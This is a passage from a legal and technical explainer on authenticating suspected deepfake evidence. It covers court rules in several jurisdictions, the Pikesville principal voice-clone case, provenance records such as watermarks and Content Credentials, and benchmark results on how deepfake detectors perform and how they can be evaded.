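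Article 863 is the most likely basis for sanctioning a self-represented plaintiff who uses a fake video, because it covers anyone who signs a pleading. By signing a written claim based on the video, the plaintiff certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, the facts have or are likely to have evidentiary support. If that certification violates the article, the judge must impose an appropriate sanction. A plaintiff who files an honest-looking claim and first produces the fake at trial would be harder to sanction under the article.

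An older type of rule might have stopped the *Mendones* videos sooner. The plaintiffs had filed them to try to win without a trial. Louisiana's article 966 lists the only documents a party may use for that purpose, including affidavits, depositions and certified records. A video of a witness talking is not on the list, so the plaintiffs would probably have needed an affidavit to submit one. Someone would then have had to swear to the video's origin when it was filed, instead of after the judge became suspicious.

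Connecticut has avoided the gap by covering everyone who files. Its judges now require lawyers and people representing themselves to independently verify any citations and evidence that generative AI produced, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Anyone who doesn't may lose the case. The rule should catch people who use AI carelessly. However, a person who believes a recording is genuine has no obvious reason to think the rule applies, and a forger will ignore it.

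### Rules and proposals elsewhere

The table compares who has to act under each approach. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change.

| Place | Who must act, and when | Standard | Result of failure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana (civil cases) | The lawyer, before offering evidence; a suspicious opponent, before trial | Reasonable diligence; reasonable suspicion | Contempt or discipline for the lawyer | In force since August 2025 |
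| Connecticut | Anyone filing AI-produced evidence | Independent verification | Sanctions, up to loss of the case | Issued by the state's judges |
| California | The proponent, on offering the item | Sufficient to support a finding | Exclusion | Ordinary rule; bill on AI evidence vetoed |
| New York | The proponent of AI-created evidence | Proof of reliability, plus substantial independent support | Exclusion | Bill introduced in 2025; lapses after 2026 unless passed |
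| Utah | Nobody under the drafts | None yet | None yet | Rules 707 and 901 in draft, January 2025 |
| India | The proponent and an expert, on submitting the record | Signed certificate with a hash | Usually exclusion, unless the original is produced | In force since July 2024 |
| England and Wales | The party disputing a computer's output | Some evidence of a fault | The court presumes that the computer worked | Review of criminal cases; consultation closed April 2025 |

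### California, New York and Utah

California had no special rule for AI evidence when the Daily Journal described the state's law. Senate Bill 11 would have required the Judicial Council, which writes rules for the state's courts, to review the subject and draft any necessary rules by 1 January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025, and the veto still stood in March 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB11* (2025).

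The council can still act after the veto because, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, it already has the power to make rules on admissibility. The reason Miller quotes in *Governor Nixes Bill Requiring Scrutiny of AI-Generated Evidence Impacts* concerned another part of the bill, the consumer warnings, which Newsom doubted would stop people from using AI to impersonate others.

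A second California bill, Senate Bill 574, resembles Louisiana's approach but covers legal citations. It would require lawyers to personally verify the citations in their court papers. According to ComplexDiscovery, the bill was still awaiting a final Assembly vote on 27 August 2026, four days before the deadline. Section 128.7 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure, which the court used to end the *Mendones* case, already applies to people without lawyers.

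New York's Assembly Bill 1338, introduced in January 2025, would admit evidence created by AI only if independent, admissible evidence substantially supported it and the proponent showed that this use of AI was reliable and accurate. For evidence that AI had only processed, the proponent would just have to show reliability and accuracy. These rules suit AI output that a party acknowledges. A party offering a deepfake as real will deny that AI created it, so the opponent must show that it did before the rules for AI-created evidence apply.

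Utah's evidence committee is working from the federal proposals. The Utah Supreme Court Rules of Evidence Committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) lists changes to Rules 707 and 901 as "in draft" in January 2025. Utah does not always copy federal changes, and it recently kept its existing rule on expert witnesses after the federal rule changed.

If Utah adopts a version of Rule 901(c), its text may have to be fuller than the federal draft's. The committee's papers record a state policy of putting clarifying language in a rule's text instead of its notes. Much of the federal draft's practical guidance is in the note, including the warning that a witness's recognition of a voice would not ordinarily be enough. Under Utah's policy, that warning would belong in the rule itself, where it would bind judges.

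### India's certificate and hash

Section 63 of India's Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, the evidence statute that took effect on 1 July 2024, requires a certificate each time a party submits an electronic record, whether or not anyone has challenged it. The certificate must identify the record, describe how it was produced and give details of the device. The form has one part for the party and another for an expert, and both must state the file's hash.

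India's Supreme Court held in *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar v. Kailash Gorantyal* (2020), under the previous statute, that a party who does not produce the original device needs a certificate. A party who cannot get one from whoever is in charge of the device, such as a phone company or an opponent, can ask the court to order it.

A matching hash shows that the file in court is identical to the one someone hashed earlier, but not how that file was made. For example, if a man makes a fake video and sends it to a woman, and an expert then hashes the copy on her phone, she can honestly complete the certificate and the hash will match at trial.

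The certificate is better at exposing later tampering. If someone alters a police copy after the first hash, the codes will differ. The form accepts the older MD5 and SHA-1 methods as well as the stronger SHA-256. Researchers have shown that someone can prepare two files in advance that share the same MD5 or SHA-1 code, so a careful party should use SHA-256. Needing an expert also makes even a simple exchange of phone messages more expensive to prove.

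### The presumption about computers in England and Wales

England and Wales once required a party relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had worked properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999. Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

The Post Office scandal showed the danger of presuming that computers work correctly. Courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices, often based on apparent shortfalls in an accounting system called Horizon, which turned out to be faulty. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how criminal courts should treat material generated by software. The presumption was still in force when the consultation closed on 15 April 2025.

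A stricter test of whether a computer worked may do little about deepfakes. The ministry proposed to concentrate on evidence that software generates and to leave out what a device merely records, such as digital photographs and video. The test also would not expose a forged recording, just as Canada's presumption about electronic records does not.

The Horizon cases are still relevant to who must produce evidence first. The defendants said the system was wrong, but the Post Office and its supplier held the information about its faults. Someone who says a recording is fake may likewise depend on files and account logs that the other side or a technology company controls. A rule that makes the challenger produce evidence first can be fair only if the court orders the holders to hand over those records before ruling on the challenge.

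## Tracing the fake recording of a Maryland school principal

In Maryland in 2024, detectives had the power to get logs and devices that someone challenging a recording usually cannot. On 17 January, an audio clip spread on social media that seemed to capture Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, insulting Black students, Black teachers and Jewish parents. Eiswert told detectives the same day that he had never made the remarks and believed the clip was made with AI. He suspected the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, who denied any involvement. The school district removed Eiswert from his post, and police patrolled his home after he received threats. Prosecutors later charged Darien.

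### The account behind the email

The clip first appeared as an MP3 attached to an email. A Gmail user called TJFOUST9 sent it to three staff members, including Darien, on 16 January, according to a sworn police statement cited in Lake's *A school principal faced threats after being accused of offensive language*. Another recipient passed it to a student who she knew would spread it.

Detectives spent two months sending subpoenas to Google, AT&T and T-Mobile, as Price (2024) reported in The Baltimore Sun. The records showed that someone had opened the Gmail account from an internet address belonging to Darien's grandmother, and that the account's recovery phone number was Darien's. He had told detectives he did not recognise the email address.

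These records are strong evidence that Darien sent the email but weak evidence that the clip was synthetic. Someone leaking a genuine recording would also want to hide their identity, especially in Maryland, where secretly recording a private conversation is generally a crime. The records' likelihood ratio for synthetic origin is therefore close to 1.

The evidence of Darien's motive has the same weakness. Eiswert had been investigating a payment of about $1,900 in school funds to Darien's roommate, and had told Darien that his contract might not be renewed. That would give Darien a reason to either forge a recording or leak a real one.

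The school network's logs added little evidence against Darien. He had used OpenAI tools and Microsoft's Bing Chat on 18 and 19 December and again on 15 January, the day before the email. But many teachers were using chatbots by then, and neither service let ordinary users clone a colleague's voice.

### What the experts could tell from the sound

Police quoted two expert opinions when they arrested Darien in April 2024. One expert thought the clip "contained traces of AI-generated content with human editing after the fact". The other thought someone had spliced several recordings together using unknown software. Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics professor, said he had helped with the analysis. He, another analyst and FBI experts concluded the clip was suspicious and unlikely to be authentic, according to Michigan Public's *A Baltimore-area teacher is accused of using AI* (2024). The police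 chief went further, announcing "conclusive evidence" that the clip was not authentic and that AI had generated it.

The experts agreed that the clip was not a straightforward recording of Eiswert talking, but they did not agree that AI had made it, since a person can splice real speech by hand. The principal's union had also consulted forensic experts, who were just as cautious. According to Eiswert's later lawsuit, quoted by K-12 Dive, they considered the clip "possibly entirely fabricated using AI tools".

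Catalin Grigoras, who directs the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver, gave the opinion about traces of AI. In January 2025 he testified at a Daubert hearing, where a judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Berman's *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio* describes Grigoras's main findings. The voice spoke for 44 seconds without a breath, although adults breathe every three to five seconds. The signal had six major discontinuities, and the background noise changed across one of the breaks.

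Grigoras nevertheless wrote in his report that the signal contained "no traces of synthesized voice left by AI tools". This seems to conflict with the opinion police had quoted. He testified that someone had added background noise to cover small details that could reveal AI or editing. The clip could have been generated with AI and then edited by a person, or made by human editing alone. He thought it would be hard to build a whole speech by hand, because an editor would need a lot of recorded speech and time.

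He also lacked the original file. He had recommended that investigators obtain it, but they gave him only one or two links to a website where someone had posted the clip. The website's compression could have erased the kind of faint traces he was looking for. The email attachment had gone to three school mailboxes, so investigators could presumably have obtained a better copy.

The defence argued that the state did not know whether AI or a person had made the clip. The judge said that this was a question for the jury and did not really matter, and ruled the report admissible.

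### What the phone added

Detectives had a warrant for Darien's phone but needed nine months to get into it. Their findings went into a statement of facts that a prosecutor later read in court, summarised in Segelbaum and Griffin's (2025) *‘Life will never be the same’*. Darien had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", opened an account on a voice-cloning website and paid for a subscription. He then uploaded a recording of a private conversation with Eiswert in the principal's office in 2023. He also uploaded a file called "Pikesville Principal Being Racist.mp3" to his Gmail account. WMAR's *Disgraced ex Pikesville High athletic director sentenced for using AI* adds that he paid through PayPal and that the browsing history led to his home internet address.

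The uploaded conversation is the best evidence in the case that the clip is synthetic. Many people pay for voice-cloning software for innocent reasons, but someone who already has a genuine recording of a principal's racist remarks has little reason to upload the principal's voice to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that detectives would find such an upload in 90 percent of cases where the suspect had cloned the voice and in 0.1 percent of cases where the clip was genuine. The likelihood ratio is then 900, which would raise a juror's estimate that the clip is synthetic from 10 percent to about 99 percent.

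Public accounts do not mention police obtaining the generated audio from the voice-cloning company and comparing it with the clip that went viral. A matching file would have directly linked the software to the clip.

### A plea instead of a trial

Jury selection was due to begin on 28 April 2025, but Darien instead entered an Alford plea to one count of disturbing school operations. The other charges had included theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness. The plea meant he accepted that prosecutors could prove the case but did not admit guilt, including making the recording, though he told the judge he was taking responsibility "for my part". Judge Jan Marshall Alexander sentenced him to four months in jail.

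No jury weighed the forensic evidence. Grigoras testified only at the admissibility hearing, and nobody cross-examined a witness about the phone at trial. Press reports have been imprecise about both the plea and the evidence. WMAR wrote that Darien pleaded guilty, and an Associated Press story carried by Newsday said experts had concluded the recording was AI-generated, which Grigoras was unwilling to say in court.

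The plea is also a poor guide to how strong the defence thought the evidence was. By then Darien faced federal child exploitation charges with mandatory minimum sentences of up to 15 years, which, The Baltimore Banner observed, made the stakes of the school case much lower. He was sentenced in the federal case in November 2026 (Segelbaum, 2026, *Ex-Pikesville athletic director at center of AI case sentenced*).

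The offence, under section 26-101 of Maryland's Education Article, is to "willfully disturb or otherwise willfully prevent the orderly conduct" of a school's activities, as quoted in a court opinion on Leagle. It is a misdemeanour with a maximum of six months in jail and a $2,500 fine. The offence doesn't mention recordings or AI, so prosecutors could have won with a hand-spliced fake, and the judge was right that the method hardly mattered. If the use of AI had been an element of the crime, Grigoras's testimony alone would have left room for reasonable doubt, and the case would have depended on the phone. Maryland lawmakers considered a ban on AI impersonation in 2025 but did not pass it.

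A civil jury may still hear the evidence. Eiswert settled his lawsuit against the school district in October 2025, but Kathryn Albert, the assistant principal named in the clip, sued Darien and the district in June 2026.

### Who holds each kind of record

The police used company logs and the contents of a device, which are two kinds of provenance record. The table adds four more and shows who controls each kind and how it can fail.

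| Record | Who controls it | How it gets lost | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file and its metadata | Whoever has the file | Apps convert files and drop the metadata | Editing the metadata |
| Camera sensor pattern | Whoever has the camera | Heavy compression or resizing | Copying the pattern from other photographs |
| Software and prompts on a device | The owner, then the police | Deletion, or use of another device | Planting files |
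| Company logs | The company | Routine deletion | Using another person's account |
| Invisible watermark | Usually the AI company | Deliberate removal or heavy editing | Adding a mark to a genuine file |
| Signed Content Credentials | Whoever holds the signing key | Re-saving or uploading the file | Signing a false statement |

### The original file and the camera

*Litigation Strategies for Deepfake Evidence* advises lawyers to start testing audio or video through discovery. The most useful request is for the native file, exactly as the device first saved it. Phones and editing programs arrange the data inside a file in characteristic ways, so an examiner can check whether a video said to come straight from a phone has the structure that phone produces. A match supports the owner's account but does not show that the scene was real. A missing native file is suspicious mainly when the person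 offering the video claims to have filmed it and still has the phone.

A camera can also leave a trace in the picture itself. The light-sensitive dots on its sensor differ slightly from one another, which adds a faint fixed pattern to every photograph. An examiner takes many pictures with the camera, averages them to isolate the pattern and looks for it in the disputed image. A clear match shows that this camera took the picture. If the pattern is missing from one area, someone may have pasted that area in.

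The test needs the camera, or at least other photographs known to come from it. It can fail on a genuine picture, because modern phones combine and sharpen several frames before saving one. A match doesn't rule out a deepfake, since a phone used to film a deepfake on a screen leaves its own sensor pattern in the new video. Sound recordings have no close equivalent, although some contain a faint hum from the electricity supply, and small variations in the hum can help to date them.

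### Software on a device and logs at a company

A generator on someone's device shows that the person could have made a fake, while the prompts, source material and output can show that the person did. Some image generators save the prompt, the model's name and the random starting number in the image file. An examiner who enters the same values into the same model can often reproduce the image almost exactly, which is about the strongest evidence available that an image is synthetic.

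Finding no such traces on a device proves much less, because the maker may have used another computer or deleted the files. Police must also be able to open the device. In the Pikesville case, Eiswert had been out of his job for three months by the time of the arrest, and police took far longer to open the phone.

A suspect cannot easily alter a company's logs. The logs connect activity to an account, and investigators then have to connect the account to a person, as detectives did with Darien's recovery number. A missing log proves little, because the company may have deleted it, or the person may have run a freely available model on a private computer, which leaves no record with any company.

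Private parties have much less access. Under the US Stored Communications Act, investigators can get basic account details from a communications company with a subpoena, but they generally need a warrant for the contents. Courts have mostly read the act as barring companies from giving contents to private litigants without the account holder's consent. It is less clear whether the act covers clips stored by a voice-cloning website. In the loan case, the borrower would do better to ask the court to order the lender to have its employee download the account history. No published ruling appears to have relied on an AI company's log of what a user generated.

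### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is a faint signal that an AI system adds to the pictures, sound or text it produces, and that a matching detector can find later. Unlike metadata, it can survive copying. In July 2026 the fact-checking site Snopes used Google's watermark, SynthID, to identify a viral picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed as AI-generated. The watermark had survived screenshots, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

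A picture with a detected mark may still show a real event. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains that a SynthID detection means Google's AI created or edited all or part of the item. If a driver uses Google's AI to remove a passer-by from a genuine photograph of a crash, the photograph may carry the mark even though the crash was real. The court then has to find out what the software changed.

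A negative result is weaker evidence. Google's Gemini app has let the public check images since November 2025, but in March 2026 it could recognise only content from Google's own tools, even though other companies had begun to use SynthID.

The Gemini app has also given unreliable answers. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) asked it about the same White House image more than once and got inconsistent results. Lead Stories (2026) later found that Gemini could confuse the results for different images within one chat. Google told the site it had fixed this fault by 16 July. A screenshot of a chatbot's answer is therefore a poor exhibit. A court needs the detector's own output and a witness who can explain its error rate. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a trial can provide this, because opposing experts can dispute what a watermark means, but warns that courts may still give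 the result too much weight.

Error rates for text watermarks vary widely between tests. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested three methods against the factors US federal judges use to assess scientific evidence, including a known error rate. Each method produced 30 watermarked texts, and the detectors missed between 70 and 83 percent of them when the texts were unaltered. After another AI model paraphrased the texts, nearly all the marks the detectors had found were gone.

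One method, an open-source version of SynthID, also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4 percent). These results come from small samples and do not measure Google's own system. Tamim and Khan cite a larger study in which SynthID's detector identified 99.8 percent of unaltered watermarked texts and about half of those that had been moderately paraphrased. An expert who quoted any of these figures in court would have to show that the test resembled the text in dispute.

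Attackers have also removed many kinds of image watermark and transplanted some onto other images, according to research reviewed in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026). A transplanted mark could make a genuine photograph look synthetic, which would help someone trying to discredit it.

The closest thing to a court ruling on a watermark comes from Hubei, China, where a plaintiff's representative in a rental dispute submitted fake photographs that still carried visible AI watermarks. The judge noticed the forgery, rejected the photographs and admonished the representative, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Submitted in Chinese Court Case* (2025). No published decision appears to have depended on an invisible watermark.

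### Signed Content Credentials

Content Credentials are signed notes about a file's history. They follow a standard called C2PA, named after the coalition of companies that wrote it. A camera or program records how the file was made, adds a hash and signs the note with a secret key. Adobe Photoshop and some Nikon, Leica and Sony cameras support the standard.

Nemecek and colleagues explain that a valid signature shows which key signed the note and that nobody has changed the note since, but not that the note is true. To demonstrate this, they produced images that carried both a valid credential describing human editing and an invisible watermark identifying the same picture as AI-generated. Each check passed on its own, and only comparing them exposed the contradiction. They signed the images with a certificate they had made themselves, so a court should ask who issued the key as well as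 whether the signature is valid. A key locked inside a camera deserves more trust than one that anyone using an editing program can apply.

A photograph's lack of credentials proves almost nothing, because few photographs offered as evidence have any. Converting a signed file to another format also breaks the match with its hash, even if the picture looks the same.

### Europe's marking duty

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The duty has covered new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had a grace period until 2 December (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In June 2026 the European Commission published a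 voluntary code of practice, which is likely to become a reference point for compliance, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026).

The marking duty cannot help with older files, and a mark is useful only to someone who can check it. Ball (2026) argues in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most people who receive marked content have no access to the detectors. A litigant might need a court order to get a result from the company that runs the detector.

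Marking was patchy before the duty began. Nemecek and colleagues cite an audit in which only 38 percent of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18 percent used C2PA-style labels. Even if 38 percent of all synthetic images carried a watermark, no watermark was ever lost and a court could run every detector, a missing watermark would be 0.62 times as probable for a synthetic image as for a genuine one. A judge who started with a 50 percent probability that an image was synthetic would lower it only to about 38 percent. Wider marking should make a missing watermark more informative for images that people made casually, but much less so for deliberate fakes, because a forger can choose a generator that adds no mark.

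## How detectors perform on new and deliberately altered media

When nobody can trace a recording to a device, an account or a company's logs, a party may run the file through a detector, which, unlike a watermark check, does not depend on the maker having marked the file. Many detectors return a number that looks like the probability that the file is fake. In tests published in 2026, detectors ranged from almost perfect on short, clean voice clips to no better than guessing on video.

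### How developers train a detector

To build a detector, developers label many genuine and synthetic items and have software find differences between the two groups. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 126,600 still images from 26 recent generators and the same number of genuine photographs of similar subjects. They trained their detector on 5 percent of the collection and tested it on the rest.

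The detector filters each image to bring out fine texture, differences between colours and repeating patterns, then combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. In training, the software compares each score with the right answer, 1 for a synthetic image and 0 for a genuine one, and adjusts the detector's settings to reduce the error. It goes through the training images 150 times. The settings then stay fixed, and any image that scores above 0.5 counts as synthetic.

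A detector trained this way will use anything that separates the two groups, even if it has nothing to do with AI. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, found an example in Skyra, a model trained to detect synthetic video. One version detected 34 percent of a generator's clips when their lengths varied, but 96 percent when they all lasted about five seconds. When the researchers replaced the frames' timestamps with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, this difference almost disappeared. In Skyra's training data, ending at exactly five seconds was correlated with the label, so Skyra had probably learned to use a clip's length as a clue.

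### Why a score is not the probability that an exhibit is fake

Exactly half of the images that Ding and colleagues used for training were synthetic. Even if 97 percent of the images scoring 0.97 in their collection were synthetic, that figure would be too high for a collection in which only one image in a hundred is synthetic, because there would be far more genuine images that could score high by mistake for each synthetic one.

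Two other numbers are more useful to a court. The detection rate is the share of synthetic items the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine items it flags. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a flag.

Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of synthetic items and 5 percent of genuine ones. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 5, or 18. Suppose also that 1 percent of exhibits of this kind are synthetic. Out of 10,000 exhibits, 100 are synthetic, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Of the 585 flagged exhibits, 90 are synthetic, so a flagged exhibit has about a 15 percent chance of being synthetic.

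The probability that a flagged recording is fake can be much higher in another case. In the loan example, where phone records showed no call and the lender's employee had paid for a voice-cloning service, the judge put the chance that the recording was fake at 55 percent before considering the detector. A flag from the same detector would raise that to about 96 percent. An expert can testify about the detector's error rates, but the starting probability depends on the rest of the evidence, which the expert may know nothing about.

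### Deepfake-Eval-2024

Until 2025, most published scores for detectors came from collections that researchers had made themselves, often with old generators. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead used media that people had found suspicious. Most of it came through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit website where journalists and later the public could submit items for checking, and some came from posts that users of the social network X had flagged as possibly manipulated. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages.

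Seven people labelled the items by looking for original sources, reading fact-checks and searching for signs of AI such as malformed hands. They left out any item they could not classify. They also removed images and videos without realistic faces, so the results are of little use to a court considering a disputed photograph of a car or a gun.

The researchers measured detectors mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen synthetic item higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. GenConViT, a video detector, scored 0.96 on earlier collections and 0.63 on this one. AASIST, an audio detector, fell from 1.00 to 0.43. The average fall was 48 percent for freely available audio detectors and 45 percent for image detectors. The paper reports 50 percent for video, although the scores it prints for three video detectors give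 about 41 percent.

Commercial tools did better. The researchers tested 22 from seven companies, and the best were right on 78 percent of the videos and 89 percent of the audio clips, with a score for images between the two. Contracts prevented the researchers from saying which company's tool earned which score, so a lawyer can't use the results to choose one. The audio figure is probably too high because some of the labels depended partly on the kind of software being tested. When the labellers could find no source for a clip, they called it fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it.

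Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained human analysts are right at least 90 percent of the time. They inferred this from a check in which a second person relabeled a tenth of the items and disagreed with the first label on 7 to 9 percent of them. The true accuracy could be lower, because two analysts can agree and both be wrong. Some of the analysts' advantage over the detectors also came from being able to search for a clip's original source, since the detectors had only the file.

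### Images, voices and video in 2026

For *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues collected 638 genuine photographs and 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many as apparent photographs of real events. On average, ten specialised image detectors caught 28 percent of the AI images and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the genuine photographs. False positive rates for individual detectors ranged from 1.7 to 26.5 percent.

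Eight general-purpose AI models did better, catching 52 percent of fakes on average and wrongly flagging under 6 percent of authentic items. Some of their success came from knowledge of the news. The model Kimi judged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire to be fake partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. Such knowledge would not help with a photograph of a private bedroom.

Someone had edited two parked vehicles out of one photograph in the collection and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. None of the 24 systems tested correctly classified both the original and the edited version. Chandra and colleagues had also found that video detectors did worse when a forger had altered something other than a face. The detectors might therefore have missed an edit that put a tattoo on another man's hand, one way the video in the *Amyda* case could have been false.

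The best results come from audio. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) gives the October results of a ranking run by Podonos, which tests detectors on 4,524 short English clips and keeps the correct answers secret. Of 28 systems, 13 were right at least 95 percent of the time. The two in first place made three mistakes each. Both belong to Neural Defend, whose employees wrote the report. The company ran the software itself and sent the output to Podonos for scoring. The genuine clips came from three public collections of speech that other developers may have used for training. Podonos has also made versions of the clips that sound like phone calls, but had not published results for them.

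Accuracy can be a misleading way to compare these tools. Pindrop's detector was right on 95 percent of the clips and Hive's on only 84 percent. But Hive's flagged very few genuine clips, so a flag from it is stronger evidence that a clip is fake than a flag from Pindrop's. Hive's also missed 30 percent of the synthetic clips, so the lack of a flag is much weaker evidence that a clip is genuine than it is with Pindrop's.

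Detectors that anyone can download did badly on audio. Nine of the 11 in the Podonos ranking scored between 48 and 63 percent, when guessing would score about 50. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight such detectors on English and Spanish speech from ten voice generators. It reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to miss synthetic speech as often as it flags genuine speech. The best detector's rate was 29 percent, and four had rates of 47 percent or worse.

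Human listeners are not a good substitute for detectors. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) tested 1,768 people and compared them with participants in earlier research. The new participants recognised synthetic speech about as often as the earlier ones, but their accuracy on genuine speech was 64 percent, down from 73 percent. A listener's opinion that a voice is fake therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2, down from 2.7.

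Detectors struggled most with video. Liang and colleagues used nine generators to continue real crisis footage from its first frame. Seven specialised detectors that had earlier scored AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 averaged between 0.44 and 0.57 on these clips, depending on the generator. When set to flag 5 percent of the real clips, the detectors caught between 2.8 and 7.5 percent of the synthetic ones on average. Twenty human reviewers did better but wrongly judged 23 percent of the real clips to be generated.

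The table turns these results into likelihood ratios. A ratio below 1 points towards a genuine item.

| Test | Synthetic items flagged | Genuine items flagged | Ratio for a flag | Ratio for a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circulating images, average of ten detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% | 2.4 | 0.82 |
| Circulating images, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 38 | 0.41 |
| Voice clips, Pindrop | 96.3% | 6.2% | 16 | 0.04 |
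| Voice clips, Hive | 69.5% | 2.4% | 29 | 0.31 |
| Crisis video, average of seven detectors | 2.8% to 7.5% | 5% | 0.6 to 1.5 | About 1 |
| Crisis video, human reviewers | 60.3% | 22.8% | 2.6 | 0.47 |

### Generators missing from the training data

A detector can fail because its developers trained it before the generator existed. Ding and colleagues tested 15 published image detectors, unmodified, on images from 26 recent generators. Most were right about half the time, and three flagged at most 0.2 percent of the synthetic images. After the researchers retrained them on 12,660 newer images, five scored above 80 percent, so the old training data had limited those five more than their software design had. The researchers' own detector scored 88.5 percent.

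Retraining helped less on images from other sources. The same detector was right only 70 percent of the time on one recent collection and 68 percent on another. Its false positive rate rose from 10 percent to 26 percent on the first and 47 percent on the second. The likelihood ratio of a flag fell from about 8.5 to 2.5 and 1.8, respectively.

The extra false positives are genuine photographs that the detector labelled synthetic, so unfamiliar generators cannot explain them. The detector must also have struggled with genuine pictures unlike those in its training set. An honest proponent whose photograph comes from an unusual camera or shows an unusual scene therefore risks a false positive. An expert who relies on a detector should be able to say when its developers last trained it, and on which generators and what kinds of genuine pictures.

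### Compression, resizing and phone enhancement

People usually send recordings through apps before anyone thinks of them as evidence, and the apps change the files. Liang and colleagues simulated this by re-encoding their clips, halving the width and height, reducing the frame rate and adding a news badge. Five versions of AI models trained to detect fake video caught an average of 46 percent of synthetic clips before these changes and 1.4 percent after. If these detectors found no sign of fakery in a clip downloaded from social media, that would be almost no evidence that the clip was real.

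Adding a badge to already re-encoded clips cut the average detection rate from 30 to 14 percent, and a forger can add a badge as easily as a broadcaster can.

Compression also affects audio detection. In Sharma and Wang's test, saving synthetic clips as low-quality MP3 files raised the best detector's equal error rate from 27 to 48 percent, close to guessing. Adding white noise instead lowered the rate to 17 percent. However, Sharma and Wang altered only the synthetic clips, so the detector may have been responding to the noise itself. If so, it might also flag a genuine recording made on a noisy street.

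Neural codecs, a newer form of compression, use a trained AI model to shrink speech and then rebuild it. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that ordinary formats such as MP3 and Opus harmed detectors' performance moderately and neural codecs harmed it more. The most fragile detectors treated traces of neural codecs as a sign of fake speech, but a real voice sent through such a codec could contain the same traces.

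Phones that sharpen pictures with AI raise a similar problem, but none of these benchmarks reports how often detectors flag ordinary phone photographs. Yu and colleagues counted a photograph as AI if someone had used AI to enhance it, so flagging one was correct under their definition even if the photograph recorded a real event.

Because processing affects detection so much, both sides should test the same file, preferably the earliest copy. The area around a picture can also change the result. Yu and colleagues tested a detector called AIDE on 126 AI images shown as posts, with captions or buttons around them. It caught 12 percent as posted and 35 percent after the researchers cropped them to the picture.

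### Deliberate evasion

A forger who expects the other side to use a detector can try to defeat it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WildFakeToolBench*, measured how well this works with only public advice and software. They applied 156 image-processing tools to 105 generated images and ran six detectors on the results. The most effective tool against each detector succeeded between 25 and 100 percent of the time.

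The researchers chose and checked the tools without feedback from the detectors, so an attacker would not need access to a detector or knowledge of how it works. However, the figures describe the best tool for each detector, which the researchers could identify only after testing them all. A forger who picked one tool without knowing which detector the court would use might do worse. If the success rates count only images that a detector had caught beforehand, a detector that started with a 90 percent detection rate would end with a rate between 0 and 67 percent.

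The detector in the earlier example flags 90 percent of synthetic items and 5 percent of genuine ones. If evasion cuts its detection rate to 15 percent, the likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 18 to 3. If 1 percent of exhibits are synthetic, a flagged exhibit is then about 3 percent likely to be fake.

Evasion weakens a clean result more than it weakens a result that flags a recording as fake. In the loan case, a clean result from the original detector would have lowered the judge's estimate that the recording was fake from 55 percent to about 11 percent. If the lender's employee had used an effective evasion tool, the same result would lower the estimate only to about 52 percent, because the detector would then pass 85 percent of fakes and 95 percent of genuine recordings.

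A judge will seldom know whether someone tried to evade the detector. The right detection rate to use depends on who would have made the fake and how much trouble that person would have taken. A teenager passing on a joke is unlikely to have prepared for forensic testing, but a litigant with money at stake might have. Letting a proponent rely on a clean result would be risky when the proponent is the suspected forger. A flag is safer to use, because this kind of evasion makes detectors flag fewer fakes but doesn't make them flag more genuine items.

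Someone might also try to discredit a genuine recording by altering it so that detectors flag it as synthetic. Li and colleagues tested only generated images, so their results do not show how easy that would be.

### Why ten detectors are not ten witnesses

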